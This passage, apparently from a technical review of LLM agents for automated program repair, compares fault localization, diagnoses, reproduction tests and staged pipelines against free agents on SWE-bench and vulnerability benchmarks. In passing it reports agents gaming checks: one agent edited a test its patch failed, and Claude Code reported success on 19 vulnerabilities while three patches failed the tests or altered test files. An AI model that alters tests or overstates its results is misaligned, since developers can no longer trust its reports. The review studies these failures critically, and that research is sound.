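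OSS-CRS's *CRSBench Results* gives the outcome for three agents, with three trials per vulnerability.

| Agent and model | With the bug-introducing commit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 88.3% (546 of 618 trials) | 82.0% (241 of 294) |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 88.0% (544 of 618) | 85.7% (252 of 294) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% (543 of 618) | 84.0% (247 of 294) |

All three agents did better with the commit, by 2.3 to 6.3 percentage points. This gap may not come from knowing the location, because the two columns cover different bugs. Judging by the number of trials, delta mode has 206 vulnerabilities and full mode has 98, which add up to the 304 that the agents tried to patch. Each task also appears to have a fixed mode, since CRSBench includes the mode in task names such as "afc-curl-delta-01". The bugs in full mode may be harder to fix. To isolate the effect of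 the commit, the agents would have to patch the same bugs with and without it.

Besides the location, the commit shows what the code looked like before the bug, so an agent can see what changed and sometimes undo the harmful part. Even with this help, about 12% of trials failed. The agents that had to find the fault themselves did nearly as well, so any benefit from the commit is probably modest for models of this strength.

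The variant inputs are good at detecting patches that are too narrow, but much weaker against a broad guard at the crash site. Such guards were the largest group of symptom patches in the Kumushi study. In the price program, a variant with "1,300" would expose a patch that special-cases "1,200". A patch that skips every `None` in `total()` would pass any number of variants, because no price could crash that line any more. Only a functionality test that checks the sum for a file with commas would catch it.

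CRSBench also compares the crash site with the developers' patch. When the top line of the stack trace was in a function that the developers changed, though not on a line they changed, agents succeeded in 89.6% of trials. When it was in a file they didn't change, agents still succeeded in 80.8%. In many of these trials, the agents may have followed the crash back to its cause in another file. But an agent that put a guard at the crash site would also have succeeded if the functionality tests still passed, and the published results don't include the locations of the successful patches.

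## Does it help to pass on a diagnosis or a test along with the location?

A location specifies where the repair model should edit, but not what the edit should do. A pipeline can also pass on a diagnosis, which explains why the program fails, or a reproduction test, which should fail before the fix and pass after it. Either could help the model avoid a symptom patch, as long as it describes the fault and not only the failure.

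### SHERLOC: a diagnosis in five fields

In *SHERLOC*, Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) built a localizer that explains every location it reports. A reasoning model starts with the issue text and a tree of the repository's files. It can view a file, search for exact text, display the tree again, or list which files import each other, but it can't run code or tests. It returns line ranges with a written finding for each, after 4.7 turns on average and 20 at most.

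The Django issue django-12858 shows what a finding contains. A user sorted database records by whether a related record had a parent, using a path that ended in `isnull`. The sorting worked, but Django's built-in check of the program's settings rejected it as a reference to a nonexistent field or lookup. In Django, a lookup such as `isnull` tests a field's value, while a transform converts it. SHERLOC returned two lines of `django/db/models/base.py` and this finding, here in paraphrase:

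| Field | Finding for django-12858 |
|---|---|
| Location explanation | The check on sort orders ignores lookups, so it reports an error for a valid one |
| Root cause | `_check_ordering()` does not recognize lookups in a sort order |
| Solution idea | Make the error condition test for lookups as well as transforms at the end of the path |
| Dependencies | None outside the check, because the queries already work |
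| Testing impact | Add tests for sort orders that use lookups such as `isnull` |

A programmer could write the patch from the solution idea alone. The location by itself would leave more options open, including removing the check.

To test whether findings like this improve repair, Tamoyan and colleagues gave the findings and the locations to two agents, SWE-Agent and OpenHands. They ran each agent with five models on SWE-bench Verified. The agents could still search the code and edit anything.

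| Model | SWE-Agent, without and with findings | OpenHands, without and with findings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 38.8% → 49.4% | 38.6% → 50.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 44.7% → 54.0% | 49.4% → 53.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 45.2% → 53.2% | 44.6% → 53.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 63.0% → 63.0% | 61.6% → 62.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.4% → 70.4% | 72.2% → 67.2% |

The average gain across the ten settings was 4.39 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is 5.95 points because it uses the better of two results in each setting. The first is the result in the table, and the second keeps only the findings that a judge model rated highly and uses the agent's ordinary result for the remaining issues. The 4.39 figure is a better guide to what a pipeline could achieve, because choosing the better result afterwards inflates the average and the judge had seen the developers' patch, which no pipeline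 would have for a new bug.

The weaker models gained the most, and better locations may explain part of this. For 56% of issues, Qwen3-Coder-Next working alone edited a file that the developers had also changed, whereas SHERLOC named such a file for 88%. MiniMax-M2.5 in SWE-Agent already edited such a file for 90% of issues without help. SHERLOC's findings also made some agents more likely to produce a patch. Qwen3-Coder-Next in OpenHands produced none for 26.6% of issues without the findings and for 16.2% with them.

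The findings usually reduced token use, even where they did not improve accuracy. On average, the agents used 23.1% fewer tokens per issue, counting the tokens SHERLOC used to write the findings.

### Is it the diagnosis or the location that helps?

A direct test would give the agents SHERLOC's locations with no explanation. Tamoyan and colleagues did not run that condition. Their closest experiment, with SWE-Agent, kept the locations and removed some of the fields.

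| What the agent received | Qwen3-Coder-30B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No locations or findings | 44.7% | 74.4% |
| Locations and solution idea | 51.2% | 72.2% |
| Locations, location explanation and root cause | 50.8% | 72.0% |
| Locations and all three of these fields | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Locations and all five fields | 54.0% | 70.4% |

The solution idea and the explanation of the cause helped Qwen3-Coder-30B about equally. Either one raised its resolve rate by more than six points, and the full finding added only about three more. Perhaps the model can infer one from the other. But both versions also included the same locations, which could account for much of the gain. When Kim and colleagues merely confirmed to GPT-5 that it had opened a relevant file, its resolve rate rose by 4.6 points, about as much as SHERLOC's average gain.

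Tamoyan and colleagues conclude that useful localization depends on the diagnosis and not just on retrieving the location. Better support for this comes from another of their experiments, in which GPT-5.2 wrote findings after seeing the developers' patch. With these findings, the average resolve rate across the ten settings rose from about 53% to 77%. In the study by Sepidband and colleagues, telling a model the exact functions and lines, in addition to the right files, added only 3.6 points. The two studies used different models, and findings written from the developers' patch may reveal much of the solution. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that knowing what to change helps considerably more than knowing exactly where.

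The content of a finding matters. When the researchers gave agents a location and finding from a different, randomly chosen issue, the resolve rate fell in nine of the ten settings, so the improvement didn't come from the extra text or its format.

### Do easier issues get better findings?

The quality of a finding seems to strongly predict whether the agent resolves the issue. GPT-5.2 scored each finding from 1 to 5 for its root cause, location and solution, using the developers' patch as a reference. When Qwen3-Coder-480B in OpenHands received a finding with an average score above 4, it resolved 75.9% of issues. With findings that scored 2 or less, it resolved 20.0%, compared with its overall rate of 61.6% without findings.

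But an issue with a clear description is easier both to diagnose and to fix. The agent's results without findings show how much this matters:

| Average score of the finding | Issues | Resolved without findings | Resolved with findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or higher | 317 | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| Below 4 | 182 | 38.5% | 31.3% |

Most of the difference existed before the agent saw any finding. Good findings raised the resolve rate by 5.6 points and poor ones lowered it by 7.2. That is about 18 issues gained and 13 lost, so this setting improved by only one point overall. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because another analysis in the paper gives 71.3% instead of 80.4% for the same 317 issues.

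The same problem affects a result about line ranges. For 371 issues, SHERLOC named exactly the files the developers changed. Agents resolved 82.5% of these issues when SHERLOC's line ranges covered every edit in the developers' patch, and 59.9% when they did not. Complete coverage may have helped, but small, simple fixes are easier both to make and to cover.

### SpecRover: what should each function do?

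*SpecRover* (Ruan, Zhang and Roychoudhury, 2024), an extension of AutoCodeRover, has a model state what the code should do rather than diagnose what is wrong. Whenever the search retrieves a function, the model uses the issue to write a short description of the function's intended behaviour. The patch-writing agent receives each suspect location with its description, so it knows what that function should do as well as what the issue says about the whole program.

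SpecRover writes a reproduction test, then runs it on the original and the patched code. A reviewer agent reads both outputs along with the issue, the test and the patch. It judges the patch and the test separately, because either may be wrong, and its explanation goes back to the agent that has to correct the mistake.

In one scikit-learn issue, a function for comparing clusters crashed on text labels because the library tried to convert them to numbers. SpecRover located `check_array`, which validates input, and stated that it should skip the conversion when the text isn't numeric. The first patch caught the error from one conversion but not from another further down. The test still failed, the reviewer pointed to the later conversion, and the second patch handled both.

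Here the description and the test led to a more complete patch. But the model had inferred the intended behaviour from the complaint, so a mistake about who should handle text labels would have affected the description, the patch and the review. For example, other code might call `check_array` because it needs numbers, and rely on the error.

SpecRover resolved 93 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 57 for AutoCodeRover. SpecRover also used a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and could retry after a failed review or regression test, so the comparison doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed.

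Ruan and colleagues compared the 93 patches with the developers' and found only 56 (60.2%) equivalent. AutoCodeRover's share was similar, at 65.4% over three runs. SpecRover produced more patches that passed the tests, but apparently not a larger share of correct ones. Of the 37 overfitting patches, 29 changed the same methods as the developers' patch, so a description of what a function should do didn't reliably prevent an incorrect fix, even in the right method.

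SpecRover's reviewer was helpful but unreliable. In 119 issues for which SpecRover produced a reproduction test, 42 patches (35%) were correct. The reviewer accepted 52 patches, of which 26 (50%) were correct, and rejected 16 correct patches.

### Can an instruction make an agent look for the root cause?

A simpler option is to tell the agent to diagnose the bug itself. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* includes an instruction that forbids any edit until the agent can explain the full path from cause to symptom. The agent must:

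1. reproduce the failure with a short script
2. trace it back to the line where the program's state first goes wrong
3. name the cause as a specific claim that could turn out to be false
4. predict which inputs will fail and which will pass, then check
5. fix the code at the origin
6. test other inputs of the same kind

In the price program, the fourth step would be especially useful. An agent that blames the digit check can predict that "1200" will pass and that "1,200" and "$950" will fail, while an agent that blames `total()` has no reason to expect different results for "1200" and "1,200".

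The paper gives no separate result for the root-cause instruction, which was one of eight that each told the agent to work in a different way, such as writing tests first or exploring the code before editing. At least one of the eight runs produced a patch that passed the benchmark's tests for 305 of the 500 Verified issues (61.0%), compared with roughly 48% for eight ordinary attempts. Varying the instructions therefore seems to help, but these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the root-cause instruction. An agent would also need a way to pick the successful patch without seeing the benchmark's tests.

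After the agent wrote a fix, the researchers told it to assume the patch was wrong and to ask, among other things, whether each edit removed the cause or only masked a symptom. With up to three such audits per patch, the agent resolved 184 issues, compared with 189 from a single attempt without an audit and 213 when it retried instead. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. The audit also covered edge cases and regressions, so these results don't show the effect of the root-cause question alone. But the results give little reason to expect a model that has misunderstood a bug to notice its mistake when asked.

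### Agentless: choosing a patch with a test

A test has an advantage over a written diagnosis because a program can run it on every candidate patch. Agentless uses tests to choose which of its 40 candidates to submit after the repair model has written them, so the tests don't guide the writing.

Agentless prompts the model to write a test file that prints "Issue reproduced" if the bug is present and "Issue resolved" if it is gone. Agentless collects 40 versions and runs them on the original code. It discards those that don't reproduce the issue and keeps the most common of the rest, ignoring differences in comments, spacing and test names.

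To choose a patch, Agentless first runs the project's existing tests, except those that already fail and those whose results the model predicts a correct fix would change. It keeps the patches that break the fewest of these tests, and from those it keeps the ones that pass the reproduction test. It then submits the patch that occurs most often among those left.

| How Agentless chooses the patch | Issues resolved out of 300 |
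|---|---|
| Most common patch | 77 |
| After running existing tests | 81 |
| After running existing tests and the reproduction test | 96 |

Reproduction tests raised the number of solved issues by 15, far more than the existing tests did. This is surprising given how many of the reproduction tests were wrong. Agentless found a test that reproduced the issue in 213 cases, but only 94 of these tests reported the issue as resolved when Xia and colleagues applied the developers' correct patch.

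A wrong test often does no harm in Agentless. Agentless ignores the test if it rejects every candidate patch, and the vote is unchanged if it accepts them all. The test does harm only when it rejects the correct patches and accepts some incorrect ones.

Some tests are wrong because they require details that the fix doesn't need. In the example that Xia and colleagues use to show the format, a test for the code checker SQLFluff checks for two warnings with exact wording. A patch that gives the right warnings in slightly different words would fail.

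### Why can a reproduction test favour a symptom patch?

A bug report usually describes a failure, so a test based on it tends to check whether the failure is gone. Suppose a user of the price program reports only that it crashes on a file containing 950 and 1,200. A model could reasonably write this test:

```python
def test_issue():
    try:
        load_total("prices.txt")
        print("Issue resolved")
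    except TypeError:
        print("Issue reproduced")
```

The test correctly reproduces the crash. But like the test in the first section, it doesn't check the total, so all four patches compared in that section pass it.

The vote that follows could then favour a symptom patch. Suppose 15 of the 40 candidates skip `None` in exactly the same way. The other 25 remove commas with a simple replacement, a regular expression or a number-parsing library, and no version occurs more than ten times. If all 40 pass the test, Agentless submits the patch that skips `None`, even though most of the candidates fix the cause. A short, obvious guard can thus get more votes than a root-cause fix that the model writes in many different ways.

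A symptom patch can also pass the test while a correct patch fails it. If the user suggests that `total()` should ignore prices it can't read, the model may write a test that expects 950. Both symptom patches pass this test, and both patches that return the correct 2,150 fail. Xia and colleagues found that 5.0% of the issue descriptions in SWE-bench Lite contain a misleading solution, and 10.0% lack critical information.

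Some checks on the test don't solve this problem. The search procedure in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* runs each reproduction test with the patch in place and again with the patch removed. If the test passes both times, it never exercised the bug. The full procedure resolved 264 issues, compared with 237 without the second run. But the patch that skips `None` would still satisfy this check, because the program crashes without the patch and runs with it.

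A stronger test has to include the right result, which for this file is a total of 2,150, but models often leave this out. In the same paper, the median test from the untrained Qwen model contained no assertions (lines that check a result). Only 23.5% of the patches that passed its tests were correct by the benchmark's standard.

The researchers then trained the model to write more demanding tests. They made small, harmful changes to patches, such as shifting a boundary or returning a different value. The model earned reward when an assertion in its test failed on these wrong versions, and lost some when the test rejected a correct patch. Such a test should catch, for example, a version of `parse_price()` that returns 0. After both stages of training, the median test had 11 assertions, and 41.7% of the patches that passed were correct. Using the trained model to write only the tests, while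 the untrained model still wrote the patches, raised the resolve rate from 31.9% to 36.5%.

Better tests lead to better choices, but more than half of the patches the tests accepted were still wrong. The trained tests caught 91% of the kinds of errors used in training, but only 74% of wrong patches from unrelated systems.

### What happens when the diagnosis is wrong?

Every diagnosis depends on claims about how the code works, and a plausible false claim can shape the whole patch. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines such claims in the written reasoning of four models. The models worked as free agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose patches often run to hundreds of lines. A language model extracted 76,537 claims that could be checked against the code, the task or library documentation, and another agent then checked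 them.

At least 9.6% of the claims were false. Claims about what the task required were false less often (5.5%) than claims about how the existing code behaved (13.5%) or whether a particular fix would work (14.7%). Most of the false claims misdescribed what real functions and files did, so checking that the names exist would not catch them.

False claims often do no harm, since 96.7% of successful runs contained at least one. To find the harmful ones, Wang and colleagues corrected each of the 188 patches that failed the tests and traced the patch's defects back through the agent's reasoning. In 127 cases (67.6%), they found at least one false claim behind a defect.

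In one example, an agent working on the music server Navidrome treated an existing permission check as if it protected all changes to a playlist, but the check covered only the list of tracks. The agent's patch therefore let other users change a public playlist's details.

Only two of the 182 harmful claims were about where the code fell short of the task, the kind closest to fault localization. But such claims made up just 2.3% of all claims, so the low count doesn't show that the agents' diagnoses were nearly always right. These claims also usually rest on beliefs about how the existing code behaves, and such beliefs accounted for 69 of the harmful claims. A pipeline could therefore select the right function and still pass on a false account of what it does.

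The researchers also tested whether correcting a claim would change the patch. They replayed each run until just before the agent submitted its patch, then sent it a message with the correct information. The agent fixed the related defect in 162 of 182 cases (89.0%), typically by changing about 13 lines. This is good evidence that an accurate explanation can help an agent repair part of a patch. But only 21 corrections (11.5%) resolved the whole task, because other defects remained or the tests had missed them all along. The people who wrote the corrections already knew how to fix the patch, so a pipeline's own diagnosis would probably help less.

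The two newer models fixed the related defect every time, while the older two fixed it in 77.0% and 87.2% of cases. That makes a good diagnosis more valuable, but models that accept corrections this readily may also accept false ones. The study did not test this, since all the messages were correct.

The SHERLOC results suggest that wrong findings can mislead a repair agent. MiniMax-M2.5 in SWE-Agent resolved 74.4% of issues alone but only 61.0% when it received findings from unrelated issues. It could have searched the code and ignored them, but apparently it often didn't. Realistic errors also lowered the resolution rate, which fell from 38.5% to 31.3% on poorly diagnosed issues.

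One of those poor findings concerned django-12663, in which a database query failed on a value that Django had not yet evaluated. SHERLOC attributed the failure to the code that prepares values for comparison and suggested detecting and evaluating such values there. The developers instead changed a different file, where they altered how a query determines the type of its output. The agent that received this finding did not resolve the issue.

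A free agent may discover such a mistake. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one agent assumed that a library treated versions 5.4 and 5.4.0 as equal, then dropped that assumption when its own check failed. A repair stage like the one in Agentless can't do this, because it gets only a window of code and doesn't run anything before writing the patch. If it also received a diagnosis, it would have little evidence to check the diagnosis against.

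A pipeline could instead check the diagnosis before passing it on. Tamoyan and colleagues ran SHERLOC five more times per issue and had GPT-5.2 compare the results, this time without seeing the developers' patch. It approved 281 of the 499 findings, and the earlier judge had also rated 79.0% of those highly. The researchers haven't yet tested whether agents repair more bugs when they receive only the approved findings. The comparison can also miss an error if all six runs agree on the same wrong cause.

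## Do staged pipelines write fewer symptom patches than agents that edit freely?

No published study seems to have used the same model in staged pipelines and free agents and compared how many symptom patches pass the tests. Researchers have instead compared how many issues the systems resolve, how many accepted patches fail stronger tests, and what goes wrong in rejected patches. These results offer some evidence about symptom patches but don't consistently favour either design.

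### Agentless and SWE-agent in 2024

The first comparison strongly favoured the pipeline. On the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite, with GPT-4o in both systems, the Agentless pipeline resolved 32.0%, while SWE-agent, an agent that freely browses, edits and runs code with its own set of commands, resolved 18.3%. Xia and colleagues also found that in 52.0% of issues, Agentless edited the function that the developers had changed, compared with 42.3% for SWE-agent.

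Better locations explain only part of this lead. Agentless edited the right function about 1.2 times as often as SWE-agent but resolved about 1.75 times as many issues. Another likely reason is that Agentless wrote 40 patches per issue and used tests to choose one, while SWE-agent worked on a single patch.

When Agentless submitted its most common patch without running tests, it resolved 77 issues instead of 96. Its lead over SWE-agent, which resolved 55, fell from 41 issues to 22. Agentless still benefited from a vote among 40 candidates. To isolate the effect of staging, researchers would have to give SWE-agent 40 attempts and the same selection method, or limit Agentless to one patch.

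### One model in three systems

The lead did not last. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three systems on SWE-bench Verified, all running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The free agent OpenHands resolved 53.0% of issues, Agentless 50.8%, and Tools + Claude, a simpler free agent from Anthropic, 49.0%. The gap in resolution rate between the two free agents is larger than the gap between either one and Agentless.

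The researchers then examined what went wrong in 150 issues that at least one system had failed to resolve. One of their categories, evasive repair, closely matches a symptom patch. The system wraps the failing code in an exception handler or a check for missing values, which prevents the crash but leaves the flawed logic in place. In django-16938, for example, Django crashed while exporting records because a custom query setting conflicted with an optimization. The patch tried the optimization and ignored any error, when the right fix was to make the two work together.

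Counting only evasive repairs would miss some symptom patches, because they also appear in other categories. In sympy-12420, a stack trace ended in a function that had received an empty list, and the system patched that function. The fault was in the caller, which should have checked the values before passing them. Liu and colleagues class this as a localization failure caused by the stack trace.

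Agentless and the two free agents failed in different ways. Localization errors occurred in 51.3% of the issues that Agentless failed. About half of the issues that the free agents failed involved an error while testing and revising the patch, a stage that the researchers consider absent from Agentless. Some of these errors make it easier for a bad patch to survive. In django-16454, for example, the agent's patch failed a test that the agent had written, so the agent changed the test.

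A second model that reviewed OpenHands's work and corrected its course resolved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to resolve. Liu and colleagues report that the review prevented some evasive repairs. A second attempt without review would probably have resolved some of the 24 too, but the result suggests that review can help a freely editing agent avoid symptom patches without fixed stages.

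A major limit of the study is that it examined only failed issues, so it excluded any symptom patch that passed the benchmark's tests.

### Patches that pass the system's own test

*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) found a large difference in favour of the pipeline. The study counted patches that passed the system's own reproduction test but failed the benchmark's tests. A symptom patch often behaves this way, because it stops the failure described in the issue and little else. SWE-agent produced such a patch in 17% to 26% of the tasks it patched, and Agentless, the pipeline, in 4% to 5%. Both systems ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

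These rates are hard to compare because they depend on how often a patch passes the system's own test at all. Suppose two systems each patch 100 issues:

| | Pass the system's own test | Of those, fail the benchmark | Reported rate | Share of passing patches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 60 | 20 | 20% | 33% |
| Second system | 10 | 5 | 5% | 50% |

The second system has the lower reported rate even though its test is less reliable, because a test that rejects good patches also rejects many bad ones. Agentless could resemble the second system, since more than half of its reproduction tests rejected the developers' patch in the earlier Lite experiment.

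Another possible reason is that SWE-agent usually writes its test after its patch. If the agent has misunderstood the bug, the test may contain the same misunderstanding. Agentless generates its tests separately from its patches, so the two are less likely to share a mistake. Ceka and colleagues also credit the pipeline's structured validation for the lower rate. This would be an advantage of Agentless, but it comes from how the pipeline tests patches, not from locating the fault first.

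The same study found that staged pipelines write patches more like the developers'. On easy issues that the systems resolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 51.1% of Agentless patches and 48.5% of AutoCodeRover patches were the same as the developers' patch apart from layout, names or values, compared with 29.6% for OpenHands and 17.2% for SWE-agent. This is some evidence for staging, because a patch nearly identical to the developers' almost certainly fixes whatever theirs fixes. But the other patches aren't necessarily worse, since agents that edit freely often leave extra files in their patches, and a fix can be correct without resembling the developers'.

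### Accepted patches under stronger tests

A symptom patch that SWE-bench accepts may fail a better test. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests, ran them on patches that SWE-bench had accepted, and looked for patches that behaved differently from the developers' own. Two of the researchers then reviewed the differences by hand. The team also fixed SWE-bench's test-log parser, which had sometimes misread a line of description as a test name.

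Yu and colleagues list each system's score before and after these changes. Converting the percentages into numbers of issues gives the following results for systems that share a model:

| Benchmark and model | System | Design | Accepted patches, before → after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless | Staged | 254 → 248 | 2.4% |
| | AutoCodeRover | Staged | 231 → 227 | 1.7% |
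| | OpenHands | Free | 265 → 259 | 2.3% |
| | Tools + Claude | Free | 245 → 241 | 1.6% |
| Verified, GPT-4o | Agentless | Staged | 194 → 192 | 1.0% |
| | AutoCodeRover | Staged | 192 → 189 | 1.6% |
| | SWE-agent | Free | 116 → 112 | 3.4% |
| Lite, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Agentless | Staged | 122 → 115 | 5.7% |
| | OpenHands | Free | 125 → 122 | 2.4% |
| Lite, GPT-4o | Agentless | Staged | 96 → 91 | 5.2% |
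| | AutoCodeRover | Staged | 92 → 90 | 2.2% |
| | SWE-agent | Free | 55 → 51 | 7.3% |

Neither design has a consistent advantage. Across the Verified rows, the staged systems lost 1.7% of their accepted patches and the free agents lost 2.2%. Across the Lite rows, the staged systems lost 4.5% and the free agents lost 3.9%. Each system lost between two and seven patches, so a single patch can change the ranking.

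The true shares of wrong patches are probably higher, because the researchers found weak tests in only 26 Verified tasks and 23 Lite tasks. Their method also can't strengthen the tests for an issue that no system has resolved, because it needs an accepted patch to compare with the developers' patch.

Also, at least one of the lost patches is better described as an incomplete fix than as a symptom patch. In an issue from the plotting library seaborn, a function that fits a curve to data had to cope with missing values. An IBM agent's patch dropped missing values from each coordinate separately and raised an error if the two lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test, in which the same points were missing both coordinates, but failed when only one coordinate was missing.

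*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* searched for wrong patches more thoroughly, but only in the output of three agents: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. Its tool, PatchDiff, prompts a model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with another. It found that 29.6% of accepted patches behaved differently from the developers' patches. The researchers inspected 77 of these and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. After adding the patches that failed the projects' existing tests, they estimated that 11.0% of accepted patches were wrong.

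Comparing this 11.0% with the manual reviews of AutoCodeRover and its successor SpecRover tells us little about staging. Those reviews found that roughly 35% to 40% of the issues with plausible patches had no correct one, but the reviewers required a patch to have the same effect as the developers' patch, while the PatchDiff study counted only patches that were certainly incorrect. The benchmarks and models also differed.

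One of the patches is a clear symptom patch, and it edits the same check as the developers' patch. SymPy doesn't allow points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2), because the expression for a coordinate's imaginary part counted as true even when that part was zero. The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part was known to be nonzero. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which allowed ordinary points but also ones with imaginary coordinates. SWE-bench's tests didn't catch the error. A pipeline that confined the edit to this check could have written the same patch.

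### Four designs on 19 vulnerabilities

A more recent comparison reaches a different result from the 2024 one. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, tested four designs on 19 Java vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge:

- The fixed workflow selects suspicious functions from the crash trace and other program analysis, prompts a model for corrected versions, and tests them. If they fail, it adds the errors to the prompt and repeats the process.
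- The single agent chooses its own searches, edits and tests, using tools made for patching.
- The multi-agent system divides the work among specialized agents, including one for diagnosing the root cause and one for reflecting on failures.
- Claude Code is a general coding agent that can run any command and write its own scripts.

Every design received the project's functionality tests, the commit that introduced the bug and an input that triggered the crash. A patch succeeded if it stopped the crash and passed the tests.

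| Design | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Multi-agent system | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | Not tested | 16 of 19 |

The fixed workflow did about as well as the two specialized agent designs with GPT-5, but it repaired six fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The multi-agent system had the best result with GPT-5 and the worst with Sonnet, so dividing the work among specialists doesn't guarantee a better patch. With only 19 vulnerabilities, differences of one or two could easily be chance.

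All four designs had the commit, which gave them a strong clue to the location. This may have helped the fixed workflow most, because it has the least ability to search. Xu and colleagues point out that a workflow guided by the crash trace can miss a cause in shared data or global variables outside the functions in the trace.

The fixed workflow also had instructions to change as few lines as possible, while the single agent had instructions to fix the root cause. A guard at the crash site is often the shortest patch, so this difference could have affected the number of symptom patches. The study can't show whether it did, because it counted a guard that stopped the crash and passed the tests as a success.

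The agent designs failed in different ways. Claude Code reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities, but in three cases its patch failed the functionality tests or it had modified test files. The multi-agent system sometimes kept retrieving code without settling on a location. Even some of its successful repairs took 42 to 60 calls to its agents, compared with five to eight for most others.

One vulnerability in ZooKeeper, a system for coordinating servers, came from a loop that counted the colons in a server address. The loop never ended because each search began at the start of the text and found the same colon again. The multi-agent system with GPT-5 successfully removed the cause by making each search start after the previous colon. Claude Code stopped before checking its patch against all the triggering inputs.

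With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the fixed workflow used about 8,000 to 115,000 tokens per successful repair, compared with about 103,000 to 367,000 for Claude Code.

In a second study of vulnerabilities, *VulnResolver* (2026), a two-step pipeline based on Agentless did better than a free agent, resolving 48.8% of issues against 37.5% for SWE-agent with the same model. Adding two agents to the pipeline, including one that searches the code adaptively, raised the rate to 75.0%, which suggests that a pipeline can gain a good deal from more freedom within its stages. The two studies may disagree partly because they tested different free agents, SWE-agent and Claude Code, which give a model quite different tools.

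### When the fix belongs in several places

A narrow edit region can prevent a complete fix when a bug needs changes in several places. In the Django example where both `escape()` and `urlize()` had to change, a pipeline that located only `escape()` could not have fixed the bug completely.

Ceka and colleagues measured both correct and incorrect patches that several systems wrote with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their comparison covered 424 Verified tasks, including 34 that annotators expected to take a developer one to four hours.

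| Who wrote the patch | Lines changed, all tasks | Files changed, all tasks | Lines changed, hard tasks | Separate places changed, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 38.7 | 1.26 | 115.9 | 6.41 |
| Agentless | 22.0 | 1.01 | 33.2 | 1.76 |
| AutoCodeRover | 23.0 | 1.03 | 35.0 | 1.58 |
| SWE-agent | 101.5 | 2.96 | 133.2 | 5.00 |
| OpenHands | 474.2 | 5.18 | 259.7 | 5.41 |

On hard tasks, the developers changed more than six separate places on average, and the two staged systems changed fewer than two. In a sample of patches the researchers read, Agentless sometimes fixed one location correctly and missed the others. SWE-agent handled extensive changes better but often wrote needlessly complicated patches for simple bugs. Much of the extra size of patches from agents that edit freely comes from new files, on average 1.6 per patch for SWE-agent and 4.0 for OpenHands.

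Agents that were free to edit several files didn't always do better than a staged pipeline. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the pipeline Agentless and two free agents, OpenHands and Tools + Claude, each resolved 55% to 58% of the issues that developers had fixed in one file. On issues with fixes in several files, OpenHands resolved 25.3%, Agentless 18.3% and Tools + Claude 11.3%.

Only six of the 497 patches that Agentless produced changed more than one file. It resolved 13 issues that the developers had fixed in several files, and in 12 of these its patch changed just one. Liu and colleagues say that some of these 12 patches may be simpler fixes that work equally well, and that others may leave part of the fault in place where no test checks for it.

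Newer agents that edit freely also miss files. *Beyond Accuracy* tested four agents on 404 Java and Python bugs that each required changes in at least two separate regions. The share of bugs for which an agent edited every file the developers had changed was only 40% to 75%, depending on the agent. Bugs were harder to repair when the necessary edits were more varied and more scattered.

Claude Code passed all the tests for 92.8% of the bugs, but no agent edited every file the developers changed for more than 75.3%. At least 17% of Claude Code's attempts must therefore have passed while leaving at least one of those files unedited. As with Agentless, these patches could be equivalent fixes or partial ones.

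The researchers also built Maple, a tool that lets an agent look up how the code in a repository fits together. It raised Gemini CLI's repair success by about 21%, mainly through better localization. The agent could still edit anything, so it avoided the risk of a fixed edit region. The study included no staged pipeline, so it doesn't directly measure the harm from restricting edits to a narrow region.

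### How much does staging matter in 2026?

The 2024 scores are far out of date. According to Mehtiyev and Assunção, the best system on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard resolved about 79% of issues in February 2026. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the flaws and contamination described earlier make the leaderboard a poor guide to which system is best in late 2026.

Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The difference between frameworks running the same model shrank over three generations of Claude.

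| Model | Frameworks compared | Issues resolved | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands and SWE-agent | 53.0% and 33.6% | 19.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | OpenHands and SWE-agent | 70.4% and 66.6% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Sonar and OpenHands | 79.2% and 78.3% | 0.9 |

The frameworks also increasingly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Two frameworks had the same outcome on 71% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93% with Claude Opus 4.5.

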